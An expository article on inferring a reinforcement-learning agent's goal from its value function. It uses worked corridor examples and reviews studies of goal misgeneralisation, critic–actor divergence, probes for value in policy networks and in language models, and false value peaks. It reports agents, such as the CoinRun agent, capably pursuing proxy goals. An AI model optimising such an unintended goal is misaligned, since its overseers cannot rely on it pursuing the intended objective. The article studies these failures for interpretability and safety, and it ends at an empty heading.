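# Inferring an agent's goal from its value function: what goes wrong beyond simple environments, and what must be assumed

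## What a value function is, and how it reveals the goal in a small maze

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act so that it collects as much reward as it can. A value function gives, for each situation the agent can be in, the total reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. Engineers compute value functions mainly to train agents, but an observer can also use one to infer an agent's goal. If the values in a maze rise towards one cell, the agent is probably heading there. This inference works almost perfectly in a small maze. In larger or less tidy settings it can go wrong at several points, and how much an observer can then recover depends on what they are willing to assume about the goal in advance.

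### States, rewards and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state s (in a maze, its current cell) and takes an action a (a move in one of four directions). The dynamics, P(s′ | s, a), give the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. In most mazes these probabilities are all 0 or 1, because a step to the right always moves the agent one cell to the right unless a wall blocks it. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

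The reward function, R(s), assigns a number to each state. Some authors assign the number to each step instead, as R(s, a, s′), but R(s) is enough for a maze. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh's robot-learning lecture from Seoul National University, also uses R(s). The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 now.

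The value function V adds up the discounted rewards that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows its policy π:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

The superscript matters, because a value belongs to a state and a policy together. A cell two steps from the exit has a lower value under a policy that wanders at random than under one that walks straight out. The action-value function Q is the same expectation for an agent that first takes a particular action and follows the policy afterwards:

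Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

Averaging Q over the actions that the policy might choose gives back V. Put the two together and the result is the Bellman equation, which most of the field's algorithms rest on:

V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

The value of a state equals its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. For the best possible policy, the average over actions becomes a maximum, and the resulting values are usually written V*. Reward and value can differ greatly in the same cell. For example, a cell with no reward can have a high value because it is next to a rewarding cell.

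In a large environment nobody can tabulate V, so a neural network has to estimate it. Many algorithms do this with an actor-critic arrangement. As *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) defines the two parts, the actor is a policy with adjustable parameters, and the critic estimates the actor's value function and supplies a critique at each time step, which the algorithm uses to update the actor. According to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), a review of the field, that critique takes the form of a temporal-difference error:

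δ = R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the difference between the critic's prediction for a state and the updated estimate after one more step. Suppose the critic assigns 0.5 to one maze cell and 0.9 to the next, and the agent steps from the first to the second without reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31. The error is positive, so training raises the estimate for the first cell and makes the actor more likely to take that step again. The critic is itself a value function, so an observer who can inspect such an agent's internals can read the value function directly.

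### Why an observer would want the goal

Knowing an agent's reward function is more useful than knowing only how it behaves in mazes like those it has already solved. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes their reason for caring about it: the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A policy is in effect a long list of moves for one layout. If a wall shifts, some of those moves will be wrong, but the goal "be at the exit" will still be right, and a planner can work out the new moves from it.

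Inferring an agent's goal also matters for safety. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10. Everything else gives 0. During training the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it mostly ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. In a second experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

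Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent trained to maximise a reward function R still acts capably in a new environment but collects little reward, because it appears to optimise some other reward function R′. Langosco and colleagues call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, defines goal misgeneralisation more briefly as behaving like an R′-maximiser everywhere but like an R-maximiser only in the training environments. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to any kind of machine learning and also requires that the system still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

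The requirement separates goal misgeneralisation from incompetence, and the two need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of how the world responds to its actions. A better world model makes the agent more competent, but if the agent scores its plans with a biased reward model, this could make matters worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

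Langosco and colleagues also give a test for whether an agent "appears to optimise" something. They compare the probability of the agent's path under a mixture of goal-seekers, one for each possible reward function, with its probability under a mixture of unoptimised policies. In a small gridworld where the goal had moved, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that still walked to the old location was goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had merely memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The calculation was feasible because every candidate reward function was simple, giving 1 in one cell and 0 in all others. The researchers concede that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments, where it is also hard to say which goals to include.

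Better training can reduce the risk. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises expected value across environments, but not when it approximately minimises the worst-case expected shortfall from the best achievable result. In the experiments, methods of the second kind were more robust but did not always find the policy that minimises this shortfall, so an observer who receives a finished agent still has reason to check its goal.

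Watching the agent in its training environments can't show which of the two goals it has, because both lead to the same moves there. Even in new environments, its behaviour can fit several goals. An agent that runs past coins to the end of a level could be following "go right" or "go to the tall wall", and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour "go right". This ambiguity makes it tempting to look inside the agent, at its value function.

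### The five-cell corridor

A row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, is enough to show the method. The agent can step left or right, and every step succeeds, except that a step left from cell 1 leaves it where it is. Being in cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). The other cells give no reward. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent follows the best policy, which is to always step right.

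We can compute the values by working backwards from cell 5, which has value 1 because its own reward is 1 and no rewards follow. The agent gets from cell 4 to cell 5 in one step, so the Bellman equation gives V(4) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Similarly, V(3) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, V(2) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and V(1) = 0.9 × 0.729 ≈ 0.656.

| Cell | Steps to cell 5 | Reward | V | Q, step left | Q, step right |
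|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.656 | 0.590 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | episode over | episode over |

Someone who sees only the cell numbers and V, and does not know where the reward is, can still identify the goal. The values rise steadily from every other cell towards cell 5, which has the largest value and is the goal. The observer does not need to know the discount factor for this. With γ = 0.5 the values would be 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which rise more steeply but still peak at cell 5. An observer who does know γ can also work out distances from the values. With γ = 0.9, cell 2's value of 0.729 is 0.9³, so cell 2 must be three steps from the goal.

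The corridor does not have to be straight. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a deterministic maze with a single rewarded goal, the best achievable value of a state is γ^d, where d is the length of the shortest path to the goal. A cell separated from the exit only by a wall, but twelve steps away on foot, therefore has a value of about 0.28, well below the 0.9 of the cell in front of the exit. Because values rise along the passages toward the exit, an observer who always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest value will reach it.

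### What made the reading work

Six things held at once in the corridor:

- There was one target state. A single cell carried all the reward, so there was only one thing to find.
- The agent received the reward in that state, for being there, and the reward therefore counted in full in the cell's own value.
- The observer had every state on the list and could be sure that no better one was missing from it.
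- The values were exact solutions of the Bellman equation, where a trained critic offers estimates.
- The observer knew the dynamics.
- The policy followed the values. The agent really did step to the neighbour with the higher value, so the values described something it would act on.

The observer needs to know the dynamics to conclude that the agent was on its way to cell 5, because that depends on which cells are neighbours and what a step does. Picking the largest of the five numbers doesn't require this knowledge. The values provide only part of it. Letcher and colleagues point out that Q-values in a maze show whether an action brings the agent closer to the goal, but if two cells are equally far from the goal, they don't show which of the two the action leads to. Their own paper addresses the reverse of the observer's problem, taking the reward functions as known and solving for the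 dynamics. The Bellman equation relates rewards, values and dynamics, so solving it for one of them requires getting the other two from another source.

Any of the six conditions can fail while the other five hold, so an observer would have to check each one separately for a network that has learned a game from screen pixels.

### A target state, a reward function or a prediction

In the statement "the goal is cell 5", the goal is a target state, a place the agent tries to reach. Many goals are not like that. Langosco and colleagues say in a footnote that by "goal" they mean goal-directed behaviour in general, not just goal states. Letcher and colleagues likewise allow a goal to be any function of the state, with a single target state as a special case.

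From here on, "goal" means the reward function, which is broader than a single target state; the text says "target state" when it means the narrower sense. A reward function can represent things that a single cell cannot, such as a small penalty for every step, two exits with different rewards, or a region to avoid. It is also harder to identify. Ng and Russell began by characterising the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and an observer needs assumptions about the form of the goal to choose one from such a set.

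Sometimes, though, the observer wants a description that predicts behaviour in new environments, and neither a target state nor a reward function is certain to provide one. Suppose there is a coin in cell 5, at the right-hand end of the corridor. The five values rise from 0.656 to a peak of 1 in cell 5 whether the agent's goal is the coin or the right-hand end. If the coin is then moved to cell 2 and the agent starts in cell 3, it will go left if its goal is the coin and right if its goal is the end. An observer who had the correct target state for the old corridor, and even a reward function that fitted it perfectly, still couldn't predict which way the agent would go.

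Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, sought a predictive description of agents' goals directly from their behaviour. They trained 108 agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had only one such goal each, and the other 96 were trained on a second goal in a later stage. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and counted which object it reached first, over 100 runs per pair. The mazes covered all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes no agent had trained on. For each agent, they fitted one score per object, so that the difference between two scores gives the odds of choosing one object over the other. The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of pairs left out of the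 fitting. This is good evidence that the agents had coherent preferences in situations outside their training.

Shape tended to affect the agents' preferences more than colour, and features of the first goal continued to influence their choices after a second stage of training that did not reward those features. Someone who knew only the latest reward function would have missed this. However, the scores cover only choices between two objects in one family of small mazes, and Brown and Young got them by running the agents in the new mazes, which an observer reading a value function hopes to avoid doing.

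## Choosing which value function to read

In the corridor, the agent acted on a single value function. A trained agent may contain several networks that estimate value, or none, and the easiest one to read may have little to do with how the agent behaves. The usual candidates are the critic in an actor-critic agent, the Q-network in a value-based agent, and a probe. A Q-network estimates Q(s, a) for every available action. If the agent has neither a critic nor a Q-network, or if its developers discarded the critic after training, the observer can train a probe, which is a small model that estimates value from the policy network's activations (the numbers its internal units produce for a given input).

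### The Q-network chooses actions, the critic only predicts

The Q-network has the strongest case of the three because the agent uses it to choose actions. Apart from occasional random moves for exploration, a value-based agent takes whichever action has the highest Q-value. In cell 4 of the corridor, that is a step right, with a Q-value of 0.9 against 0.729 for a step left. Even if training had produced wrong Q-values, the agent would have acted on them, so an observer who reads them is reading what drives its behaviour.

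Only comparisons between actions in the same state affect what the agent does. If we add 5 to both Q-values in cell 2, the agent still steps right, but an observer looking for the state with the highest value would now pick cell 2. A search for peaks relies on comparisons between states, which we can't check against the agent's behaviour.

A critic affects behaviour less directly. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the actor-critic algorithm behind most of the experiments discussed here, training adjusts the critic to reduce the average squared difference between its predictions and targets computed from the rewards the agent later collected. The actor has a different objective, and its training uses the critic's predictions only to estimate whether an action was better or worse than expected. After training, the actor doesn't use the critic at all, so removing the critic's output would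 leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

Even during training, the critic's predictions need not shape the actor's goal. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, set out the algebra. The prediction serves as a baseline b, which the algorithm subtracts from the reward before it updates the policy. If b does not depend on the action, it contributes nothing to the average update:

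Σ_a b ∇π(a | s) = b ∇ Σ_a π(a | s) = b ∇1 = 0

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and the sum vanishes because the probabilities always add up to 1. A good baseline makes the updates less noisy, but even a bad one leaves their average direction unchanged. *WCM* (2026), a paper on training robot policies, fixed the critic's output at 0 for every observation. The resulting policy did better on unfamiliar tasks than a policy trained with a learned critic, at comparable performance on familiar tasks. The policy trained with the fixed critic acquired any goal it had without a value function to copy it from.

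In practice, PPO typically also uses the critic's predictions for later states to stand in for rewards further ahead, as in the γV(s′) term of the temporal-difference error, so errors in those predictions can push the policy in the wrong direction. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that the critic also affects which experiences the agent collects. Some extra training objectives improved the critic's predictions but biased the policy's updates so much that they could keep it from reaching the best policy. So the critic influences the actor, but it doesn't give the actor a goal. It is evidence about the actor's goal mainly because the same rewards shaped both.

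A critic may also reflect policies other than the agent's current one. Some developers fit critics to stored data from many earlier versions of an agent, each with its own policy. *PAVE* (2026) uses such a critic for robot control and describes it as modelling a mixture of behaviour policies, so its scores are not unbiased estimates for the current policy. An observer who reads this kind of critic learns partly about the earlier versions.

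### A critic that valued the wall and an actor that walked through it

Langosco and colleagues tested directly whether an actor and its critic had learned the same goal, using the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They averaged the critic's output for 950 images from different stages of the game's levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also computed how strongly each part of the image affected the output, and the end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did. An observer reading this critic would conclude that the agent wants to reach the end wall.

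Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. An actor with the critic's apparent goal should have stopped at the wall, or come back to it after passing through. The trained actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there, and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's output peaked around time step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, and the agent then moved away from that position. The researchers concluded that the actor was pursuing "move right" while the critic valued "move to the wall", and that neither was the intended goal of getting the coin. They added that such a mismatch between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralisation even if the critic had learned the true value function.

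This is the clearest evidence against treating a critic as a readout of the agent's goal, but it has limits. In training, being next to the wall meant that a reward of 10 was moments away, so the critic's high value there was a correct prediction. The far side of the wall was new to both networks. The experiment shows that the two extrapolate differently, but it doesn't show how well they agree on ordinary levels. This is still a problem for an observer, who can only distinguish between candidate goals in situations the training didn't cover.

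Later work has mostly studied the policies. In *CoinRun*, a standard agent reached a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, barely more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. The baseline estimates how often an agent hits the coin in passing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measured how well its failing policies did on the proxy goal, and the scores suggested that the policies were still capable and were pursuing that goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the maze in which the original agent had preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They traced the preference to agents detecting the goal object through one colour channel, a choice they call arbitrary. No one seems to have repeated the permeable-wall test, so the actor-critic result rests on one game and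 one training set-up.

Independent sources also support the idea that the two networks learn different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, notes that an actor needs features useful for choosing actions, while a critic needs features useful for predicting returns. To measure the difference, Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents on Procgen, the suite of procedurally generated games that includes CoinRun, using either a shared network for actor and critic or two separate ones. They then estimated how much information the internal features carried about several quantities. The table shows how these estimates changed from shared to separate networks.

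| What the features reveal | Actor's features | Critic's features |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations came one after the other | −96% | +324% |

The critic's features became better at identifying individual training levels. This helps the critic predict reward in those levels but could make it less reliable in new ones. The actor's features became less specific to a level and more informative about actions. If networks specialise like this whenever the architecture lets them, the actor and critic probably sometimes generalise differently.

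They can also agree and both be wrong. *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (2026) describes a policy for dosing tumour treatment that started by imitating a successful teacher and collapsed during further reinforcement learning. The teacher held back at first and eventually cured the patient. The collapsed policy gave a low dose from the first step and settled for managing the tumour indefinitely. At 96% of the states along the teacher's successful path, the critic gave the collapsed policy's action a higher value than the teacher's. Reading this critic would have predicted the policy's behaviour quite well, but not which treatment earned the reward. (How errors of this kind change an inferred goal is a subject of its own.)

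### Looking for value inside the policy network

An observer who looks in the actor for its goal may not find a value function there, because a policy can be perfect without containing one. Garcin and colleagues give the example of an agent on an assembly line that accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. The most compressed features that still support the best policy have only two settings, one for "accept" and one for "reject". Two situations that call for the same action get the same setting, even if their expected future rewards are very different, so the value function can't be recovered from these features.

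Real networks are not compressed this far. The actor's features carried 37% more information about value when the networks were separate, which suggests that a probe might recover some of it. Some algorithms also train the actor's network to predict value. Phasic Policy Gradient, a relative of PPO that Garcin and colleagues also studied, does this periodically through an extra output. But the network may not use the information that a probe can extract from it.

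Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, tried to find it without labels. They trained PPO agents to play Pong against each other and mainly studied a capable one with separate networks for policy and value. Pong is a zero-sum game, so if a situation is worth f(s) to one player, the same situation seen from the other side, s′, should be worth f(s′) = −f(s). Their probe learned from pairs of this kind by minimising

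L = (f(s) + f(s′))² + α[(1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)²]

The first part penalises values that don't cancel. A probe that outputs 0 for everything would incur no penalty, so the part weighted by α pushes the outputs towards 1 or −1. The method adapts Contrast Consistent Search, an earlier technique for finding a language model's knowledge in its activations without labelled answers.

Some versions of this loss found the value in the late layers of the value network. In the policy network, the unlabelled probe instead found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Only a supervised probe, trained to reproduce the value network's outputs, recovered a representation of value in the policy network.

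The loss can favour a probe that reads which side the ball is on over one that reads the true value. Suppose a feature is +1 when the ball is on the player's own side and −1 otherwise. It changes sign when the players swap views, so it satisfies the consistency part exactly, and it is always 1 or −1, so it satisfies the other part too. Its loss is 0. Now suppose the player is slightly ahead and the true values are 0.3 and −0.3. These also cancel, but they incur a penalty of α(0.7² + 0.7²) = 0.98α. The all-zero probe incurs 2α, so the loss rules out that useless answer, but it also favours any clean binary feature over a graded value. In Pong, the most prominent binary features concern the ball.

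The project was exploratory and its results are qualitative. Dumas and colleagues did not measure numerically how well the probes matched the true discounted reward, and they did not thoroughly test a normalisation step meant to remove the ball features. The agent was also hard to study because its value network's estimates stayed mostly constant until the ball had already gone past. One commenter suggested editing the game, for instance by moving the paddle so that it misses the ball by increasing distances, to check whether a candidate feature falls as expected reward should.

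Another asked what could replace the symmetry between players in a single-player game. The comments under the post by Dumas and colleagues include notes by Robert Klassert, a member of the project, that propose recording a near-optimal policy and several noisy versions of it, and training probes v on their activations with some mixture of four losses:

- the squared temporal-difference error, which enforces the Bellman equation;
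- the squared difference between v(s_t) and the discounted reward that the agent actually collected from that point on;
- the negative of the variance of v, which penalises probes that give every state the same value;
- a penalty that pushes the policy's value in each state to be at least as high as that of its noisy versions.

The temporal-difference and collected-reward losses both need the true rewards. Dumas and colleagues discuss the objection that this is "cheating", and it is for someone trying to discover a goal. If a policy network for the corridor has five units, each of which switches on in a different cell, a linear probe can fit any five values by assigning one to each unit. A probe trained on a reward for reaching cell 5 outputs values that are highest at cell 5, while one trained on a penalty for reaching it outputs values that are lowest there, even though the network and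 its behaviour are the same. The probe's success shows that the network keeps track of where the agent is, but the goal comes from the rewards the observer chose for training the probe.

Leaving out the rewards causes the opposite problem. Suppose the observer requires only that the values be consistent over time, so that v(s) = 0.9 × v(s′) for each step the agent takes to the right. The corridor's correct values meet this condition, but so do five zeros, and a probe can easily converge to zeros during training. (Without discounting, any constant would meet it.) The variance term rules out the zeros, but the negated correct values also meet the condition and have the same variance. These would describe an agent moving steadily towards the cell it most wants to avoid.

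Klassert gets information about the agent's preferences without rewards by comparing the policy with noisy copies. This assumes that the policy does better by its own goal than a noisier version would, which seems reasonable for a competent agent, but probing cannot establish it. The commenter who objected to true rewards suggested looking at how a feature affects behaviour instead, but noted that what actually happens after an action may differ from what the agent was in some sense expecting. Modelling what a system wants may therefore require modelling what it believes as well.

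A more modest way to detect an objective inside a network is to probe for the location of each candidate target. A policy that heads for cheese in a maze has to carry the cheese's location through to the layers that select the move, whereas a policy that heads for the top-right corner doesn't need it. Probing can therefore narrow the list of candidates without any value labels. However, it works only for candidates the observer has thought of, and it doesn't show whether a policy seeks cheese or avoids it, since both require the cheese's location. A fixed target such as a corner is harder to detect because its position never changes, which leaves a probe nothing to track. There may also be no separate part of the policy that encodes its goal, since many small rules, each useful in training, could together make it behave like a reward-maximiser.

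### When the agent sees only part of the world

So far, we have treated value as a function of the world's state. Many agents see only part of that state, so their expected reward depends on the history h of their observations and actions. We write their value function as V^π(h), which averages over all the states that are possible given h.

Suppose that the reward of 1 in the corridor is in cell 1 or cell 5 with equal probability, and the agent can see only the cell it occupies. An agent in cell 3 that has read a sign pointing to the reward has a value of 0.9² = 0.81. Without the sign, its best plan is to walk to one end and, if that is empty, walk to the other, which gives a value of 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.67. An uninformed agent in cell 4 has a value of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.75. This is lower than the informed agent's value in cell 3, even if the reward is in cell 5, right next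 to the uninformed agent. A high value therefore reflects what the agent knows as much as where it is. If the agent has a memory, the observer is reading a function of the memory's contents, and a peak corresponds to a state of that memory, which several states of the world could produce.

Without a memory, the agent must rely on the current observation. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) examines such a case in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent sees the part of the map around it, its health and its inventory. It gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting stone or mining a diamond, and 0.1 for each unit of health gained, with an equal penalty for each unit lost. The remaining reward depends on which achievements the agent has already completed, but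 the agent has no record of them.

The critic of this PPO agent used the inventory as a proxy for how far the game had progressed. Its values started high and fell towards zero over the episode. When Naderi and colleagues added wood, then a wooden pickaxe, then stone, then a stone pickaxe to the inventory in an otherwise unchanged opening scene, the value generally fell. They also swapped inventories between early and late scenes, and in 89.1% of pairs the late-game inventory lowered the value of both scenes. An observer looking for the state of highest value would therefore find the opening of the game, with an empty inventory, which is not a plausible goal for the agent.

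Comparing edited versions of the same scene was more informative than comparing different moments in the game. In 95.61% of scenes, the value was higher when a diamond was in view and the agent had the iron pickaxe needed to mine it than when one or both were missing. In 99.31%, the value was higher with a ripe plant, which the agent can eat for a reward, than with an unripe one. Holding everything else fixed removes the effect of how much reward remains, but the observer needs a list of things worth changing.

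In Crafter, the actor's behavior also seems to have made sense given the critic's values. The agent ended 69.0% of its episodes by walking into lava, which stops the game without the penalties of a slow death, and the critic's value was negative just before 71.84% of those deaths. This is only a correlation, since the critic doesn't select the actions here either, but it suggests that the divergence in CoinRun doesn't occur in every game.

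### Critics in language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve how language models reason. In the most common set-up, the model receives a prompt x, such as a mathematics problem, and writes a response y. A program checks the answer and returns a reward R(x, y), usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The value of the prompt is the expected reward, V(x) = E[R(x, y)], which with these rewards is the model's chance of answering correctly.

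PPO estimates this value with a critic. Choi and colleagues point out that a language model's critic is about as large as the model being trained and roughly doubles the resources needed. The methods they describe as among the most widely used now do without a critic, so a model trained with them has none to inspect. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. If correct answers earn 1 and incorrect ones 0, and 6 of 8 are correct, the baseline is 0.75, so each correct answer is 0.25 above it and each incorrect one 0.75 below. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, also uses groups this way, and RLOO compares each response with the others sampled for that prompt.

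Where a critic exists, its accuracy depends on how far the problems are from those it trained on. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared an ordinary critic, which outputs a number directly, with a generative critic, which writes text to arrive at its estimate. The generative critic's squared error was modestly lower on familiar problems and less than half the ordinary critic's on AIME24, a set of harder competition problems. The ordinary critic also got worse during training as the model moved away from its starting point. These figures only compare the two critics, so they don't establish that either is accurate enough to infer goals from.

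An alternative is to read value from the model's activations. Choi and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict a language model's success from its hidden states and measures of its uncertainty about each token (word fragment) it writes. On held-out prompts, the probe was competitive with a separately trained, full-sized critic, and often more accurate. This held across four models, the largest of them GPT-OSS-120B, and for tasks including mathematics, coding and tool use. Their algorithm uses the probe in place of a critic during training. The probe had more information than the critic, because it could also use activations from a finished response, but the result still shows that a model's chance of success is easy to read from its internals.

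In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would answer correctly, then removed the probe's inputs, starting with the least important. The probe performed about as well with under 1% of its inputs left, and they call these remaining units value neurons. To test whether the model depends on them, they took a 7-billion-parameter model and set the top 1% of units to zero in one layer at a time. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers. Zeroing the same number of random units left it at 74.6%. Zeroing the top units hardly changed factual recall in one layer where they also tested it.

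Such a large and selective drop shows that the model relies on these units for something, which a probe alone could not show. Xu and colleagues still describe the evidence as preliminary. The selected units overlap with those that have unusually large activations, so removing them may damage the model more generally, and probes trained on different samples might select different units.

Both probes also trained on the correctness reward, so they have the same built-in answer as the supervised probes in Pong. They show that language models carry information about whether they will get an answer right. A student can know perfectly well that an exam is going badly without caring about the result, and a prediction of correctness inside a model is no better evidence that the model is aiming at correct answers. Looking for the peaks of such a value function would turn up the easiest prompts. (Another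 approach treats the scores a language model gives to possible next tokens as Q-values, which leads into the problem of recovering a reward.)

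## Reading the states of highest value, and when they are not the goal

Suppose an observer has chosen a value function, and every value in it is exactly right for the agent's policy. The obvious next step is to repeat what worked in the corridor: find the states with the highest values and conclude that the agent is trying to reach them. This can give the wrong answer even with perfect values, because value measures the reward still to come, and a state can promise a lot of reward without being what the agent is after. (Errors in a learned value function create further false peaks, which are a separate problem.)

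### How to find the peaks

A global maximum is a state whose value no other state exceeds. If the observer can list all the states, they can find one in a single pass through the list. But an agent may have several goals, so it also helps to look for local maxima, which are states with values at least as high as those of the states around them.

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) describes a system that records every transition the agent makes and uses this record to decide which states are "around" a given one. A state s is a local maximum if V(s) ≥ V(s′) for every state s′ that the agent has reached from s in one step, and a local minimum if V(s) ≤ V(s′) for all of them. Cell 4 of the corridor is not a local maximum, because the agent has stepped from it to cell 5, which has a higher value. The system also finds the most likely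 path from a local minimum to a local maximum, which gives people a short demonstration of the agent's strategy.

Sequeira and Gervasio, who wanted to help people judge an agent's abilities, claim only that maxima "may denote acquired preferences or favorable situations". They add that characterising all the situations in which maxima occur would take more experiments.

Under a literal reading of the definition, every state is both a maximum and a minimum if V is the same everywhere. A state that ends the episode also counts as both, whatever its value, because it has no next states. An observer therefore has to treat final states separately.

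### Peaks in the wrong place

In the original corridor, cell 5's own reward counted towards its value. Many programs instead attach the reward to the step that leads into a state, and count only rewards from the next step onwards. If the agent gets its reward on entering cell 5 and the episode then ends, no reward is left to collect in cell 5, and V(5) = 0. The values become:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
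|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V, reward for being in cell 5 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| V, reward for entering cell 5 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The agent behaves identically in both cases, but the peak has moved to cell 4, and the goal now has the lowest value in the corridor. An observer who knows which convention the program uses can correct for this by checking where the policy goes from the peak, but that requires knowing the policy and the dynamics as well as V.

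The correction stops working when there is more than one reward to collect. For example, suppose a corridor of three cells has a coin at each end, each worth 1 when the agent picks it up. The agent starts in the middle, and γ is still 0.9. It takes the left coin, walks back through the middle and takes the right one.

| Situation | Rewards still to come | V |
|---|---|---|
| Middle cell, both coins left | 1 now, 1 two steps later | 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 |
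| Left cell, one coin left | 1 after a delay of one step | 0.9 |
| Middle cell, one coin left | 1 now | 1 |
| Right cell, no coins left | none | 0 |

The value is highest before the agent has achieved anything and lowest when it has finished. Counting each coin in the state where the agent picks it up doesn't solve the problem, because the values along the path are then 1.63, 1.81, 0.9 and 1. The value peaks at the first coin, and the completed task has only the third-highest value.

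A short calculation shows when this happens. If the outcome of each action is certain and r is the reward for the step from s to s′, then V(s) = r + γV(s′). The value therefore falls on any step where

r > (1 − γ) V(s′)

With γ = 0.9, value falls on any step whose reward is more than a tenth of the next state's value. Value rises while the agent works towards a reward and usually falls when it collects one. In a single-goal maze, value falls only once, at the very end, so the fall is easy to overlook.

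The critic that Naderi and colleagues studied in Crafter shows the same pattern in a trained agent. Each achievement gives reward only once, so an exact value function would also tend to fall as the game went on. In one episode they plotted, the agent had nearly everything except the diamond by step 300. The value stayed close to zero until the agent found a diamond around step 610, when it rose briefly.

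As the inventory swaps showed, the critic uses the inventory as a sign of how much reward remains, which can make useful tools look undesirable. An agent needs a wooden pickaxe to collect stone, but the critic typically valued a scene with stone and a wooden pickaxe less than one with stone and no pickaxe. An agent that owns the pickaxe has already received the reward for making it.

Low values late in the game also help explain why the agent so often walked into lava. An agent that has completed every achievement can gain reward only by recovering health, which it must first lose. Suppose it loses a unit of health on the next step, for a reward of −0.1, and recovers it 19 steps later, for a reward of 0.1. With this agent's discount factor of 0.99, the total is −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ −0.017. Walking into lava is worth more than that, because it ends the game with no penalty and so has a value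 of 0. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava and did much better on the two hardest achievements, eating a plant and collecting a diamond.

This explanation isn't complete, because the agent collected a diamond in only 35.0% of episodes. It died in lava in 78.0% of those episodes, but also in 64.2% of the episodes in which it had not found a diamond and could still have earned more. Food, water or energy was nearly exhausted just before 99.2% of the lava deaths, so the agent may have been avoiding an imminent loss of health. The critic was also learned in a single training run, so some of the pattern could be error. But the rules of the game make value fall over an episode, and it would do so even with a perfect critic.

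### Tied peaks and goals of equal value

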